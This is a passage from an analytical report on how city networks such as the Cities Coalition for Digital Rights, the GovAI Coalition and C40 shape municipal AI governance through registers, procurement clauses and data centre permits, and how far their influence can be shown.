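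This is a real change in practice, if the officials' accounts are accurate. But they have some reason to present their work favorably, and a more careful form doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. Amsterdam can't easily measure what its register achieves, because it has little evidence beyond comments from users and from residents who attend its workshops. A more convincing measure would be the number of systems that officials corrected or abandoned because they had to register them, or the number of residents who used an entry to overturn a wrongful decision.

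## What the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights has changed

The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights promoted the Eurocities register template, but its own standard, a declaration of five principles on technology and residents' rights, is much broader. More than 60 cities have joined by signing it. There is little evidence that signing has changed how they use AI, and the Coalition has had hardly any staff to check. Its influence is easiest to see in Brussels, which published a digital rights charter after taking part in a pilot with UN-Habitat.

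### What a city signs

The Coalition describes the principles in its 2018 declaration as "evolving". In short, they are:

1. Everyone should have affordable internet access on equal terms, and the skills to use it.
2. Everyone should have privacy and control over their personal data, in physical as well as virtual places. This includes anonymity and the right to know who uses the data and why.
3. Everyone should be able to understand the algorithms and AI systems that affect them, and to challenge unfair ones.
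4. Everyone should be represented online and have a say in the technologies designed for them.
5. Everyone should be able to use the technologies they choose, and cities should run their digital services on open and ethical standards.

The declaration contains no deadlines, numerical targets or reporting requirements. It mostly describes what everyone should have, so it is hard to tell when a city has broken it. The signatories also promise to share best practices and learn from one another, which a city can do by attending meetings.

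To join, a city need only review a checklist of digital rights actions and fill in a form (UN-Habitat, 2020). *Twenty-six cities sign up to protect digital rights* (Andrews, 2019) reported that the Coalition had 26 members in April 2019 and wanted to sign up 100 cities in 100 days. It had 45 by January 2020, and more than six years later it had only a little over 60.

### One full-time job for fifty cities

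By early 2023 the Coalition's managers had told members, in a draft of the *CC4DR City-Members' Commitment Package*, that its "future existence is not assured" unless it reorganised. Members paid no fees. An official in Barcelona spent 15 to 20 hours a week on projects, communications and administration, and an official in Amsterdam spent 10 to 16 on coordination. Together they did about one full-time job, with some help from partner organisations.

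The draft proposed two levels of membership. An "observing" city would sign the declaration, make one of its technology offices responsible for digital rights, and assess its whole administration with a common tool. It would also carry out at least two local digital rights initiatives and attend the annual meetings. A "leading" city would do all of this and choose at least two further tasks, such as lending a member of staff for eight hours a week or hosting the deputy mayors' meeting. Unlike the principles, most of these duties were specific enough to check.

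The duties do not appear to have become conditions of membership. When 32 cities met in Bordeaux that October, the Coalition announced six missions and three services: a think tank, a training academy and a "lab" to help cities with particular problems. The press release, *CC4DR presented its Global Package for Digital Human Rights in cities* (2023), does not mention the duties. The members did share some of the leadership. Two cities led each mission, according to the Coalition's *Looking forward to 2024*, and Toronto and New York led the one on AI.

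A June 2026 resolution by the metropolitan authority, Bordeaux Métropole (2026), is more direct evidence. It describes the authority as already a member because it had signed the declaration. If signing was still enough for membership in 2026, the extra duties were at most voluntary.

According to the same resolution, the Coalition was active at that point but still informal, so it could not sign contracts or raise or spend money in its own name. Members had discussed turning it into a non-profit organisation at their 2025 annual meeting in Porto, and had asked Bordeaux to register it as an association under French law. Bordeaux's council agreed, with one vote against, and authorised one of its councillors to stand for president. The founding assembly had not yet taken place.

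Bordeaux agreed to pay €7,000 for 2026 as a "supporting" member. Even if 60 cities paid that much, which seems unlikely, the total would be €420,000 a year, less than 1% of what C40 spent in 2023. That would still pay for several permanent staff, which the Coalition has never had.

### The 2024 survey of AI governance

Toronto and New York surveyed cities online in May and June 2024 to find out how they used and governed AI. They sent the questions to members and circulated them among partner organisations. Twenty-nine city representatives responded, but only 13 reached the end, so the number of answers varies from question to question. The Coalition's *AI Governance Maturity Survey Results* gives these figures:

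| Answer | Share | Number answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City already uses AI | 52% | 25 |
| City plans to use AI | 32% | 25 |
| City uses generative AI | 76% | Not given |
| Better services or quality of life are a top motive for using AI | 88% | 17 |
| Pilot projects are a priority | 47% | 17 |
| An AI strategy is a priority | 41% | Not given |
| An AI policy is a priority | 12% | 17 |
| City has no AI policy | 76% | 17 |
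| City has no generative AI policy | 77% | 13 |
| City plans specific AI policies | 80% | 15 |
| Data ethics is very or absolutely important in AI systems | 88% | 16 |
| City has a review process for data ethics | 31% | Not given |
| City takes part in sharing knowledge on AI for public good | 56% | Not given |
| Local government's role in regulating AI is important or very important | 82% | 16 |
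| Too soon to know whether AI will help or harm digital rights | 54% | 13 |
| AI is heading in a helpful direction for digital rights | 31% | 13 |

The 76% without an AI policy are 13 of 17 respondents. With a random sample of 17 cities, the true share could plausibly lie between 53% and 90%, and this sample was not random. Officials chose whether to respond, and more than half of those who did respond did not finish the survey.

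The published survey results do not measure the Coalition's effect, and a larger sample alone would not have changed that. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether members changed after joining. The published results also do not separate members from non-members, so they cannot show whether members did better than other cities. The Coalition said the results were not meant to be generalised.

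The survey is still informative because it was probably biased toward cities that were ahead of others. It went mostly to cities that already knew about digital rights and were probably working on them, yet most of those that answered had no AI policy nearly six years after the Coalition's launch. They also gave writing one a low priority, so the fact that 80% planned to do so is less reassuring. Cities without an AI policy may still govern AI through their privacy or procurement rules.

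Seven respondents named the frameworks that guided their rules. All the European cities mentioned the EU's AI Act, while the American ones mentioned federal or state policies. Respondents also mentioned the Coalition and the GovAI Coalition, an American group of public agencies. Seven answers are very few, but they suggest that cities look first to their own governments and lawmakers.

The Coalition later used the survey selectively. Its *Developing a rights-based AI governance at city level* (2025) repeats the encouraging figures, including the 88% who valued data ethics and the 80% who planned AI policies, but leaves out the 76% without a policy and the small share with a review process. It also describes cities' use of AI as continuing to grow, which a single survey can't show.

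### Moscow

Moscow joined in November 2019, while it was using facial recognition on a mass scale. That use is hard to reconcile with the second principle, which promises people anonymity in physical places. The Coalition's website nevertheless presented Moscow's digital projects, including the online referendum platform Active Citizen, as in line with the Coalition's aims, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Cities Coalition for Digital Rights endorses Smart Moscow*.

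The Coalition suspended Moscow in March 2022, within a week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the *Statement on the suspension of Moscow's membership*, Barcelona and Amsterdam cited the invasion and the closure of independent media, which they said made it impossible to uphold freedom of expression and democracy. They did not mention surveillance. The Coalition's blog lists posts from 2018 to the end of 2025, and none has a headline about facial recognition in Moscow.

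There is no sign that the Coalition ever publicly challenged Moscow over its cameras, though other members may have objected in private. The Coalition could clearly act quickly against a member, because it did so over a war that the national government had started, after leaving the city's own surveillance alone for more than two years.

### Sydney

When Sydney signed the declaration in 2019, some people expected it to restrict surveillance there. Biometric Update's *Digital rights declaration signed by Sydney could limit public facial recognition* based this expectation on the city's pledge to protect personal information in physical spaces, and did not mention any new local rule.

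The Coalition's blog has no headline about Sydney in the years that followed, although a restriction on facial recognition prompted by the declaration would have been an obvious success to publicise. The city also had limited power over the problem. The campaign group Digital Rights Watch was worried about a national face-matching system and about links between local, state and federal databases. The City of Sydney could set rules for its own cameras, but it governs only a small part of the metropolis and has no authority over the federal government.

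Digital Rights Watch had written to more than 400 Australian councils asking them to support the declaration, but Sydney was the only Australian city to have signed.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam developed an algorithm called Smart Check to help detect welfare fraud, and dropped it after trials. The declaration ought to encourage decisions like this, but nothing in the public record links this one to the Coalition, whose blog has no headline about Smart Check. Amsterdam co-founded the Coalition and employed its coordinator, so the welfare department could have picked up ideas about digital rights from colleagues elsewhere in the city government. But those ideas could have spread within the city government without a network.

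Amsterdam built a fraud model, tested it and gave it up. Its experience could have been more useful to other members, because few other cities know what it learned. Officials in climate networks told Richelsen and Hansen that they particularly wanted to hear what had gone wrong elsewhere, but the Coalition's headlines are mostly about launches, strategies and new commitments.

### What active members reported

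For *People-Centered Smart Cities*, Calzada, Pérez-Batlle and Batlle-Montserrat (2021) sent a questionnaire to 13 member cities in November 2020. They chose these cities for their active part in running that year's general assembly, and described them as the network's "avant-garde". Pérez-Batlle and Batlle-Montserrat worked for Barcelona's city council and represented it in the Coalition, and Calzada advised UN-Habitat, a Coalition partner.

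Some of the cities' answers were surprisingly unflattering. They ranked accountable decision-making in AI lowest among their priority areas, and the principle on algorithms last of the five principles. They cared most about getting residents online, which is understandable during a pandemic. Their political leaders also gave less support to working within the Coalition than to protecting digital rights at home.

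Cities varied widely in how they considered digital rights in their AI work. Porto reported that all its AI projects had a data protection assessment, and London had carried out an ethics review before using machine learning to measure how busy the city was during lockdown. Toronto's representative did not believe anyone had assessed how the city's COVID-19 chatbot affected digital rights. New York's working group on facial recognition put digital rights at the centre of its work, while the city's wider work on algorithms was "less well connected" to them.

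Like the 2024 survey, the questionnaire can't show what the Coalition changed. Calzada and colleagues concluded that the cities' projects had great potential to influence others beyond the network, but did not identify a city that had copied one.

Five Dutch students (Prost, van Strien and colleagues, 2021) came closer to asking about the Coalition's influence. Through contacts provided by Amsterdam, they interviewed about 20 officials from 14 of the 48 member cities. Many said that joining had improved their work on digital rights, but those from Austin and Montreal saw the Coalition only as a catalyst for work already under way. Officials from Leipzig, which was starting from scratch, were keen to follow other members' examples.

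Leipzig is the more interesting case because it had no earlier programme to continue. But its officials were describing what they intended to do, and an eager newcomer may have found examples elsewhere. Prost and colleagues also acknowledged that active members were more likely to have agreed to an interview. Even among these, Bordeaux complained that the Coalition had produced too little tangible work, and five years later it was the city trying to make the Coalition more stable.

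### Barcelona's protocol and the UN-Habitat pilots

In February 2023 the Coalition announced that Barcelona had adopted a protocol to build human rights safeguards into its use of AI. A protocol for a city's own departments is much more specific than a declaration, but this one is difficult to credit to the Coalition because Barcelona had helped found the network, supplied one of its two coordinators and was already developing an AI strategy in 2020. Barcelona probably influenced the Coalition's ideas at least as much as the other way around.

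The pilots with UN-Habitat are better evidence, because none of the four cities involved had founded the Coalition. In March 2022 it announced that Brussels, Dublin, Sofia and Tirana would test a framework for governing digital rights. By December, according to its blog, each had a project of its own:

- Brussels was defining a policy document on digital rights.
- Dublin was developing learning modules.
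- Sofia was assessing its record and preparing a strategic document.
- Tirana was raising awareness among public officials.

Brussels launched a digital rights charter in October 2023. The pilot may have influenced it, since the charter came 19 months after the city's selection and was the kind of document the pilot was meant to produce. Neither Brussels nor Sofia is in the full member list that Calzada and colleagues published in November 2021, so the project reached beyond the Coalition's established members.

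Brussels may have already wanted a charter and joined the pilot for help with writing it. Even then, the help could have affected the charter's content, much as ICLEI seems to have influenced Hanover's climate strategy. The Coalition would share the credit with partner organisations, since its 2023 package lists leadership of the digital rights governance project among their contributions. Adopting a charter also doesn't show that Brussels runs its algorithms differently.

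### The Observatory and the 2025 recommendations

Amsterdam and Barcelona's Global Observatory of Urban Artificial Intelligence published a report on AI ethics in cities in 2021 and launched an online atlas in 2022. The Global Cities Hub lists using evidence to update policy standards among its aims. This could help with the lack of sharing that The GovLab identified, but there is no public evidence of how often officials have used the Observatory's examples.

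The Coalition issued its most detailed advice on AI in February 2025. It recommended that cities:

- develop a framework for governing AI that involves residents and strengthens the city's hand as a buyer;
- write guidelines for generative AI;
- handle data fairly and openly;
- create a public AI register, for which it suggested the Amsterdam and Helsinki model;
- assess the likely harm of an algorithm, and consider publishing the assessment.

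Most of this matches work already under way in Toronto, which led the AI mission with New York. Toronto was preparing an AI policy, a register, guidelines for generative AI and a method for assessing algorithms' impact. New York had published a plan with 37 actions in 2023. The Coalition had turned its leading members' plans into advice for everyone else, which is one way a standard can start to spread.

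The advice on impact assessments was the most ambitious part, because such frameworks existed mostly at national level and cities would have had to develop their own. Toronto was still working on its version, so other members had no tested model to copy. Members were also free to ignore the advice, which was only that they "should consider exploring" the recommendations.

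## Contract terms and data centre permits as sources of leverage

A city network can't give its members orders, but each member city can set terms for the software suppliers it signs contracts with and, in many places, for developers who need its permission to build. A supplier that breaks a contract term may lose the contract or have to pay damages. If a developer ignores a permit condition, the city may refuse to let the building open.

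A city network can increase its members' leverage over suppliers by writing template contract terms. A supplier can turn down one city that asks for its test results, but if several hundred public bodies put the same request into their contracts, it has to answer or risk losing all of those customers. The premise that networks work without binding authority is therefore only partly true, because cities are free to ignore the template, but once a city puts its terms in a contract, they bind the supplier.

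A shared contract template gives cities leverage only if members use it and companies need their business. Public bodies have written good contract terms for AI, but there is very little evidence of how suppliers have responded. In the two best-documented cases, cities used their powers over data centres before C40 launched its pact.

### Amsterdam's clauses and the EU's

Amsterdam's standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems address the problem it had with the supplier of its parking cars' software. They require three kinds of disclosure:

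- **Procedural transparency** covers the system's purpose, the main choices and assumptions behind it, the types of data it uses, and the risks the supplier found and dealt with.
- **Technical transparency** covers the inner workings, such as source code, development data and performance. The city needs this mainly for an audit or a court case.
- **Explainability** means that the city can tell someone why the system reached a particular result in their case, and which factors mattered most.

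A driver who disputes a parking fine needs the explanation, while an auditor who suspects that the cameras misread some number plates more often than others needs the technical information. Separating the two also addresses the objection that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, because the most sensitive material goes to auditors and not to the public.

Procurement specialists working with the European Commission based the EU's model clauses on Amsterdam's text, published them in 2023 and revised them in 2025 to match the final AI Act. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. Under the full version, a supplier must manage risks, document its data, provide technical documentation and instructions, and build in logging and human oversight. It must also meet agreed levels of accuracy and security, help the buyer explain decisions, and accept audits.

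For high-risk systems, much of what the contract clauses require is already in the AI Act, but they still help because a buyer can enforce its own contract without waiting for a regulator. The lighter version of the clauses may add more, since the Act places few duties on most systems that are not high-risk.

The EU clauses are a clear example of a city's standard spreading, but Amsterdam's text reached the EU with the Commission's help, not by passing between members of a city network. Public buyers do not have to use either the Amsterdam or the EU clauses. The number of contracts that include them is unknown, so their effect on what suppliers disclose is also unclear.

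### The GovAI Coalition

The GovAI Coalition has made the most ambitious attempt at common contract terms. It is not a transnational city network, because it is mainly American and includes state and federal agencies as well as cities, but it works like one in that membership is voluntary and members share templates.

San José started the GovAI Coalition after asking companies about privacy and their use of data. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, vendors were hesitant to answer, and staff at other agencies had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met in the first week of November 2023. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the coalition published its first templates in March 2024 and had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies by April 2026. San José's council had just voted to turn the coalition into an independent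 non-profit organisation, which would let it raise money from foundations.

Those numbers show a lot of interest, but they don't count purchases. An agency can join without using the templates, and the templates are free to agencies that never join.

*How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes the two most important documents. The AI FactSheet is a form that the vendor fills in during the purchase. It covers the data used to train and test the system, its measured performance, any bias, and its inputs and outputs. The paper compares it to a nutrition label. The other document is a set of standard clauses that the agency attaches to the final contract. These require the vendor to complete the FactSheet and keep it accurate, explain how the system produces its outputs, and demonstrate that it manages bias effectively.

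The clauses make a false or outdated entry in the FactSheet a breach of contract. Without them, a vendor could fill in the form to win the contract and then let it go out of date.

A case in the same article shows why a common form could help. An agency that wanted to buy AI translation software needed to compare the accuracy of competing products, but one vendor refused to share its accuracy figure, saying it was proprietary. If every bidder has to complete the same form, leaving an answer blank counts against a bidder. Honest vendors may benefit too, because they can reuse their answers for many customers.

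The coalition has also launched an AI Contract Hub with Pavilion. The hub offers contract templates and cooperative agreements, which typically let one agency negotiate a contract that others can then use. The agreements may matter more than the templates, because a small town has little chance of persuading a large vendor to accept new terms but may be able to buy on terms a bigger city has already won.

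### How vendors have responded

There is much less evidence about the vendors than about the coalition's growth. The translation company's refusal came before the FactSheet, so it shows the problem but not how well the FactSheet works. Liu (2026) notes in *How U.S. Cities Are Governing AI* that San José keeps a public inventory with technical details of the AI tools it uses. Some vendors are evidently giving the city information, but San José leads the coalition and pushes harder than most. The inventory alone also can't show whether the vendors would have refused without the clauses.

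There is no well-documented case of a vendor changing a product because of the coalition's terms. Polsky and Doty expected common terms to have this effect because, they argued, firms cannot sell different products to different jurisdictions, and state and local agencies are a significant group of customers. Their article appeared in the same month as the templates, so it is a forecast, and Doty was close to the project, having worked on AI for San José.

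Contract terms set by a coalition of cities may not change what a vendor sells to anyone else. Software companies often sell separate versions to governments and large organisations, with different settings and data rules, and a vendor could satisfy the coalition's members that way. If the coalition demands information, the vendor could provide it without changing the product, or answer in a few vague sentences, as cities can in the free-text fields of an algorithm register.

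The second reason depends on the vendor. A company that sells parking enforcement or permit software gets most of its revenue from public contracts and can't easily ignore 900 agencies, while a company that trains general-purpose models has many other customers. Polsky and Doty mention nearly $700 billion a year in federal purchasing and California's budget of $310.8 billion, but neither figure is the coalition's own spending, and AI is a small part of both.

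A city can always refuse to buy an AI tool. Long Beach, whose city government sits on the coalition's board, prohibits tools including DeepSeek, Otter.ai and Read AI because of concerns about transparency, privacy and security. Its policy was one of 24 local AI policy documents from major American cities that Liu reviewed, seven of which explicitly prohibited some uses of AI. Almost all the documents applied only to the government's own work; the exception was a New York law on employers and employment agencies. Long Beach's ban likewise covers only city government, so residents and businesses can still use those tools.

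The coalition could settle much of this by publishing how many contracts include its clauses, how often vendors strike them out, and how many FactSheets arrive complete. An even better sign would be a vendor publishing one FactSheet for all its customers, including those that never asked for one.

### The data centre pact

Permits give cities a different kind of leverage, because developers need a site to build on. Capacity's *The data centre industry has a new negotiating partner* (2026), a trade press report, says that local opposition delayed or stopped projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Local resistance was therefore already expensive for the industry before C40 became involved.

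C40's Global Urban Data Centres Pact grew out of worries that the mayors of Phoenix and Melbourne shared about electricity, water and land. They brought together mayors from ten cities at C40's summit in Rio de Janeiro in November 2025, according to the City of Phoenix's *Mayors of Melbourne and Phoenix call for local leaders*. C40 Cities' *Mayors from around the world unite* (2026) lists 41 signatories at the pact's launch on 23 June 2026, 17 of them American. Three of the original ten cities, Paris, Dubai and Hobart, were not among them.

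The pact has four pillars, set out in C40 Cities' *The Global Urban Data Centres Pact*:

| Pillar | What a data centre should do |
| --- | --- |
| Integration into the city | Reuse old industrial land or buildings, displace no one, limit noise, heat and air pollution, and fit city plans and climate targets |
| Sustainability | Use no fossil fuels on site, cause no fossil fuel plant to open, reopen or stay open longer, secure new renewable power or storage to match its demand, avoid drinking water and reuse waste heat |
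| Accountability | Publish data on sustainability and public health, talk to residents, buy locally and support local jobs |
| Fair costs | Pay for the grid, water and network upgrades it needs, and pay prices tied to its sustainability, with the surplus going into funds for local projects |

Some of these requirements would be hard to meet. A ban on fossil fuels on site would exclude the diesel generators that data centres commonly keep for power cuts, and adding enough new renewable supply to match a large site's demand would be expensive.

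But the pillars describe what developers should do, and the mayors promise much less. In the web version, C40 Cities says that endorsing cities "commit to putting forward a vision" of a good data centre and call on the industry to help realise it. A city could keep that promise without changing any permits. Capacity notes that the pact creates no binding rules, and Cassie Sutherland, a managing director at C40, said each city would have to use it as a framework for its own regulations or guidelines.

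The wording would also need to be more precise before a city could enforce it. A buyer can attach the GovAI clauses to a contract, but a planning officer can't refuse a permit because a cooling system isn't "best-in-class" unless someone defines the term. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), which aims more bluntly to stop "rampant" expansion, is organised around the powers local governments have and covers moratoriums, conditional permits, zoning, noise limits and water protection. A councillor who wants to act may find it more useful.

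C40's approach has a different advantage in that mayors who want data centre investment can sign its pact, which welcomes the centres on certain conditions. A stricter text would probably have attracted fewer mayors. They want the framework to guide negotiations with companies and governments as well as permits, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026).

### Phoenix and Seattle acted first

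If the pact changed what cities do, their new rules should come after it, or at least after the talks that led to it. In the two cities with the clearest record, the order is the reverse:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | Phoenix's mayor and council tell staff to write data centre rules |
| 2 July 2025 | Phoenix's council adopts the rules |
| November 2025 | Ten mayors begin the C40 initiative in Rio |
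| April 2026 | Seattle learns of plans for five large data centres |
| 9 June 2026 | Seattle's council votes 9–0 for a one-year moratorium |
| 11 June 2026 | Seattle's mayor signs it, and it takes effect |
| 23 June 2026 | C40 launches the pact |

Phoenix had no definition of a data centre in its zoning code and handled applications by informal interpretation. In the City of Phoenix's *Zoning Ordinance Text Amendment Z-TA-2-25-Y* (2025), staff proposed requiring developers to obtain a special permit, which the council may refuse. Noisy equipment would have to stand at least 150 feet from streets and homes. Developers would need a letter from a utility confirming that it could supply the power within two years. If a site near homes was too loud, the city would withhold the certificate that allows the building to open.

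Phoenix's council voted unanimously for new data centre rules, according to ABC15's *Phoenix adopts data center regulations, sets noise limits and zoning requirements*. The final version may be softer than the draft. Staff had wanted to require a special permit for every data centre, including those in industrial districts, but C40's case study describes the requirement as applying outside industrial areas. It also gives a night-time noise limit of 45 decibels.

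Phoenix's staff wrote that they had studied ordinances elsewhere in the United States and built on them. Neighbouring Chandler already had rules, and Mesa, another neighbour, introduced its own the day before Phoenix voted, as the City of Mesa's *Ordinance 5957* (2025) records. This diffusion did not require a global network. Phoenix probably had more influence on the pact than the reverse, since its mayor, Kate Gallego, helped start the initiative four months after the vote.

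The pressure in Seattle was local, and the Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* says the council was responding to "immense public outcry". Four companies had asked the city's electricity utility about power for five data centres, with a combined demand of up to 369 megawatts, enough for about 300,000 homes. Residents sent the council more than 37,000 letters supporting a moratorium in about 30 hours, according to KIRO 7's *Pushback swiftly grows against data center proposal in Seattle* (2026). The Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026) shows that Mayor Katie Wilson signed it on 11 June, but C40's launch release twelve days later still quoted her as "eager to sign" it.

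The timing is less conclusive for Seattle than for Phoenix, because C40 was already gathering support for its initiative while Seattle was writing its moratorium. But the City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) does not mention C40, and 37,000 letters are enough to explain the moratorium.

Seattle's moratorium stops the city from accepting or processing applications for data centres with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes, roughly the load of 16,000 homes. Existing sites may still expand by up to that amount. Even this binding rule missed two large projects that entered the permit process just before it took effect (Krieg, 2026, *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center*). A *Seattle Times* opinion piece, *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), dismissed the measure as symbolic politics with real costs.

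### What signatories have done since June

Seattle has yet to make its most important decisions. The ordinance set deadlines for city departments to propose rules on electricity, water, zoning and community benefits, and the council is expected to vote on zoning by March 2027. The council approved higher electricity rates in July 2026, according to KIRO 7's *Council approves 9.5% Seattle City Light rate hikes* (2026). According to the moratorium's text, the same round of rate changes was expected to include a separate rate for large new customers.

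The new rules will probably resemble the pact, but that would be weak evidence that the pact shaped them. Two weeks before the launch, Seattle's work plan already included the reuse of old industrial land, limits on fossil fuels for backup power, public data on energy and water, and contributions to local projects. Stronger evidence would be a detail found in the pact but not in the work plan, such as a revolving fund financed by surplus revenue from data centre charges.

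There is little evidence so far of the pact's effect on other signatories. London has a study of data centres by the consultants Buro Happold (2026) to inform its next city plan, but such plans take years to prepare, so the study is hard to attribute to the pact. Lombardy passed a law in June 2026 that speeds up approval for greener data centres, including those around Milan, but that was the region's decision, and Milan's own rules date from 2025.

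C40's examples of good practice include cities that have not signed the pact. In Amsterdam, data centres must report their energy and water use publicly, and in Des Moines, companies helped set up a training academy for technicians. C40 Cities' *Data centres are essential and expanding rapidly* also cites Singapore, Stockholm and Cape Town, which have not signed either. These cities show that the pact's aims are practical, but also that a city can pursue them without signing.

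### Whether developers would go elsewhere

The mayors argue that cities need common terms because developers could otherwise avoid strict ones by building elsewhere. Melbourne's Lord Mayor, Nicholas Reece, warned of a "race to the bottom" in which governments desperate for investment accept data centres on any terms. Hajdari's *40 mayors worldwide unite to fight back* paraphrases Gallego as arguing that, without a united front, developers will look for cities too weak to demand anything better.

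The reply is sound in principle, but it depends on who joins, because the best site outside the pact limits what members can demand. Suppose a developer expects to earn $30 million more at a site in city A than at one in city B, because A is closer to its customers. If those are the only two sites, A can impose terms that cost up to $30 million before the developer leaves. If B adopts the same terms, A can demand more. But if a county outside the pact has a site worth only $10 million less than A's, A can impose at most $10 million in costs, whatever A and B agree.

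For most data centres, that site is probably nearby. A developer that wants to serve customers in Phoenix is more likely to consider Chandler or Mesa than Milan. Phoenix has signed the pact, but no other city in Arizona has. The 41 signatories are spread over six continents, so they are poorly placed to stop neighbouring cities from undercutting one another. The City of Melbourne and the City of Sydney each govern only the centre of a metropolis, so a developer can leave their territory without leaving the urban area.

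*40 mayors join global movement to push back against data centers* (McDermott and Delgado, 2026) reports that Reece thought stricter environmental rules were unlikely to threaten Melbourne's projects, because data centres go where they find power, land and customers. This is hard to reconcile with his warning about a race to the bottom. If location matters that much, Melbourne can set strict terms alone and hardly needs the pact, but if it matters less, developers can move to cities outside the pact, and 41 members are too few to prevent that.

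A city's leverage over a data centre may depend on what the centre is used for. Some AI services need computers near their users to respond almost instantly, which gives cities leverage over those sites. Training a model doesn't require fast responses to users, so a company can do it wherever power and land are cheap. McDermott and Delgado note that many new data centres are going to rural areas because land is cheap there. Cities therefore have the least leverage over the sites that matter most for developing new models.

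Southeast Asia was the largest gap at the launch, when no city there signed. Several cities told C40 that national policies or other complications prevented them. Quezon City in the Philippines has since joined, according to C40 Cities. More than 2,000 data centres operate in six of the region's countries, and the International Energy Agency expects their energy demand to more than double within five years. The regional association, ASEAN (2026), has a guide to sustainable data centres, and Singapore sets strict efficiency rules. But the guide is addressed to national governments, which may explain why mayors felt unable to sign something separate.

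In the United States, places outside the pact, such as Chandler, have also been setting tougher terms for data centres. McDermott and Delgado report that by the time the pact launched, some states were suspending tax breaks or considering moratoriums on data centre construction. If more places do the same, developers have fewer alternatives and cities can ask for more. The pact deserves little credit for this shift, since opposition to data centres grew out of fears about blackouts, electricity bills and water use.

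Unlike the pact, a state can also set the same terms for neighbouring cities whether or not they agree. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, backed tighter state rules on data centres in December 2026. Such rules would cover Seattle and its suburbs. A state can equally override stricter local terms (preemption).

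### What contracts and permits cannot reach

A city's contract terms apply only to the system it buys, not to the same product in a private hospital or bank. Permits normally cover only new buildings and expansions, so they don't apply to most of the 1,700 data centres already in C40 cities. Some of the pact's demands also depend on powers that many cities lack. For example, Seattle can set a special electricity rate for data centres because it owns its utility, while Phoenix has to ask an outside company for a letter.

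The most serious gap in cities' leverage is over the training of AI models. Planning rules deal with a building's effects on its surroundings, such as noise, heat, traffic and demand for power. Seattle's ordinance defines a data centre by its equipment and electrical capacity, and Phoenix's draft defined it by its use for data services. Under either definition, a building that stores hospital records and one that trains a frontier model belong to the same category. Councilmember Debora Juarez said that Seattle's moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers". Even if a city kept out every large data centre, a company could train its model elsewhere and offer it to the city's residents over the internet.

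Contracts give a city a little more influence over how AI models are developed. The GovAI FactSheet covers training data, but a vendor that builds its product on another company's model may not know what went into that model. Dedyaev (2026) observes in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* that governments' reliance on private vendors widens such gaps and makes independent audits harder. A city can insist on human review, logs and a right to audit, and can refuse a product without them. It can also forbid a vendor to train on residents' records. But it has no say over the rest of the training data, the abilities the developer aims for, or the tests a model must pass before release.

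## How much city networks depend on governments and funders

The third premise, that city networks work without binding authority, is true in the narrow sense that they have no legal power over their members. But it may overstate how much voluntary agreement achieves by itself. A network's membership rules can put pressure on a city, a higher government can back the network's goals, and donors can pay for the staff and projects that make membership worthwhile. These supports are hard to separate, since C40's main penalty, for example, is the loss of help that its donors pay for.

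### What C40 asks of its members

C40 began scoring its members in 2016. A rulebook from C40 (2019) gives the minimum and maximum points for each requirement:

| Requirement | Minimum | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Join webinars, workshops and exchanges with other cities | 8 | 40 |
| Complete an emissions inventory and a risk assessment | 10 | 20 |
| Write plans to cut emissions and adapt to climate change | 10 | 20 |
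| Report each year, normally through CDP | 3 | 15 |
| Keep up a profile and case studies on C40's website | 8 | 15 |
| Set an emissions target | 10 | 10 |
| Sign an agreement with C40 | 10 | 10 |
| Attend the mayors' summit | 3 | 10 |
| Take part in C40's data collection | 2 | 5 |

Cities could earn all of these points without cutting emissions. C40 gave a city ten points for setting a target but none for meeting it, and scored its annual report on how complete and public it was. Webinars and workshops could earn a city twice as many points as its climate plans. So even in the last years that Lot and colleagues studied, C40 mainly rewarded participation and planning.

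C40 has since raised its requirements. Its standards for 2021 to 2024 required each city to have a plan in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C and, by 2024, to be on track to deliver it. C40 (2025) reports that 92 of its 97 member cities were delivering such plans. The standards for 2025 to 2030 add climate budgets, but the published text gives no thresholds for meeting the standards.

The member cities write these standards themselves. Mayors elect fellow mayors to a Steering Committee, whose 14 members approved the current standards in November 2024, according to C40. This makes the standards easier for cities to accept, but it also gives the committee a reason to avoid standards that its own members' cities would fail to meet.

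C40's staff review every member's climate plan, which the city must update at least every five years, according to C40 Cities UK's *Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 31 December 2024* (2024). The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes that C40's regional teams monitor compliance and also manage political relations with the cities. The second role gives them a reason to overlook missed requirements, because they need mayors' goodwill.

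### What happens to a city that fails

Under the older rules, a city that fell short for twelve months received a formal notice from C40's chair and had six months to catch up. If it didn't, it became Inactive for a year, after which the Steering Committee had to restore it or end its membership. An Inactive city lost C40's advisers, technical help and access to funding. It also paid its own way to workshops and could not vote or stand in Steering Committee elections.

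The current rules make a city Inactive after twelve months but set no deadline for restoring or expelling it. The membership lists that C40 published in 2023, C40 in 2025 and C40 in 2026 name these Inactive cities:

| List | Inactive members |
| --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Abidjan, Amsterdam, Houston, Santiago |
| November 2025 | Houston, Santiago |
| May 2026 | Dar es Salaam, Delhi, Durban, Vancouver |

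C40 has applied the penalty even to a city as prominent as Amsterdam. Three of the first four cities penalized regained their standing, and Abidjan's governor was on the Steering Committee within about a year. Houston may be the only city C40 has expelled, though it may instead have resigned. It was Inactive on two lists two years apart and is missing from the third, which doesn't include a reason. Its absence accounts for the fall in C40's membership from 97 cities to 96.

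The four cities newly named on C40's November 2025 list may be the first to fail the current standards, which had been in force for less than a year. Delhi completed its first net-zero plan only in 2024, so even a recent plan doesn't guarantee good standing.

Still, very few cities fail, even though C40 Cities UK reports that members must nearly triple the pace of their most important climate actions by 2030. If being "on track" required that pace, many more than four cities would probably have lost their standing.

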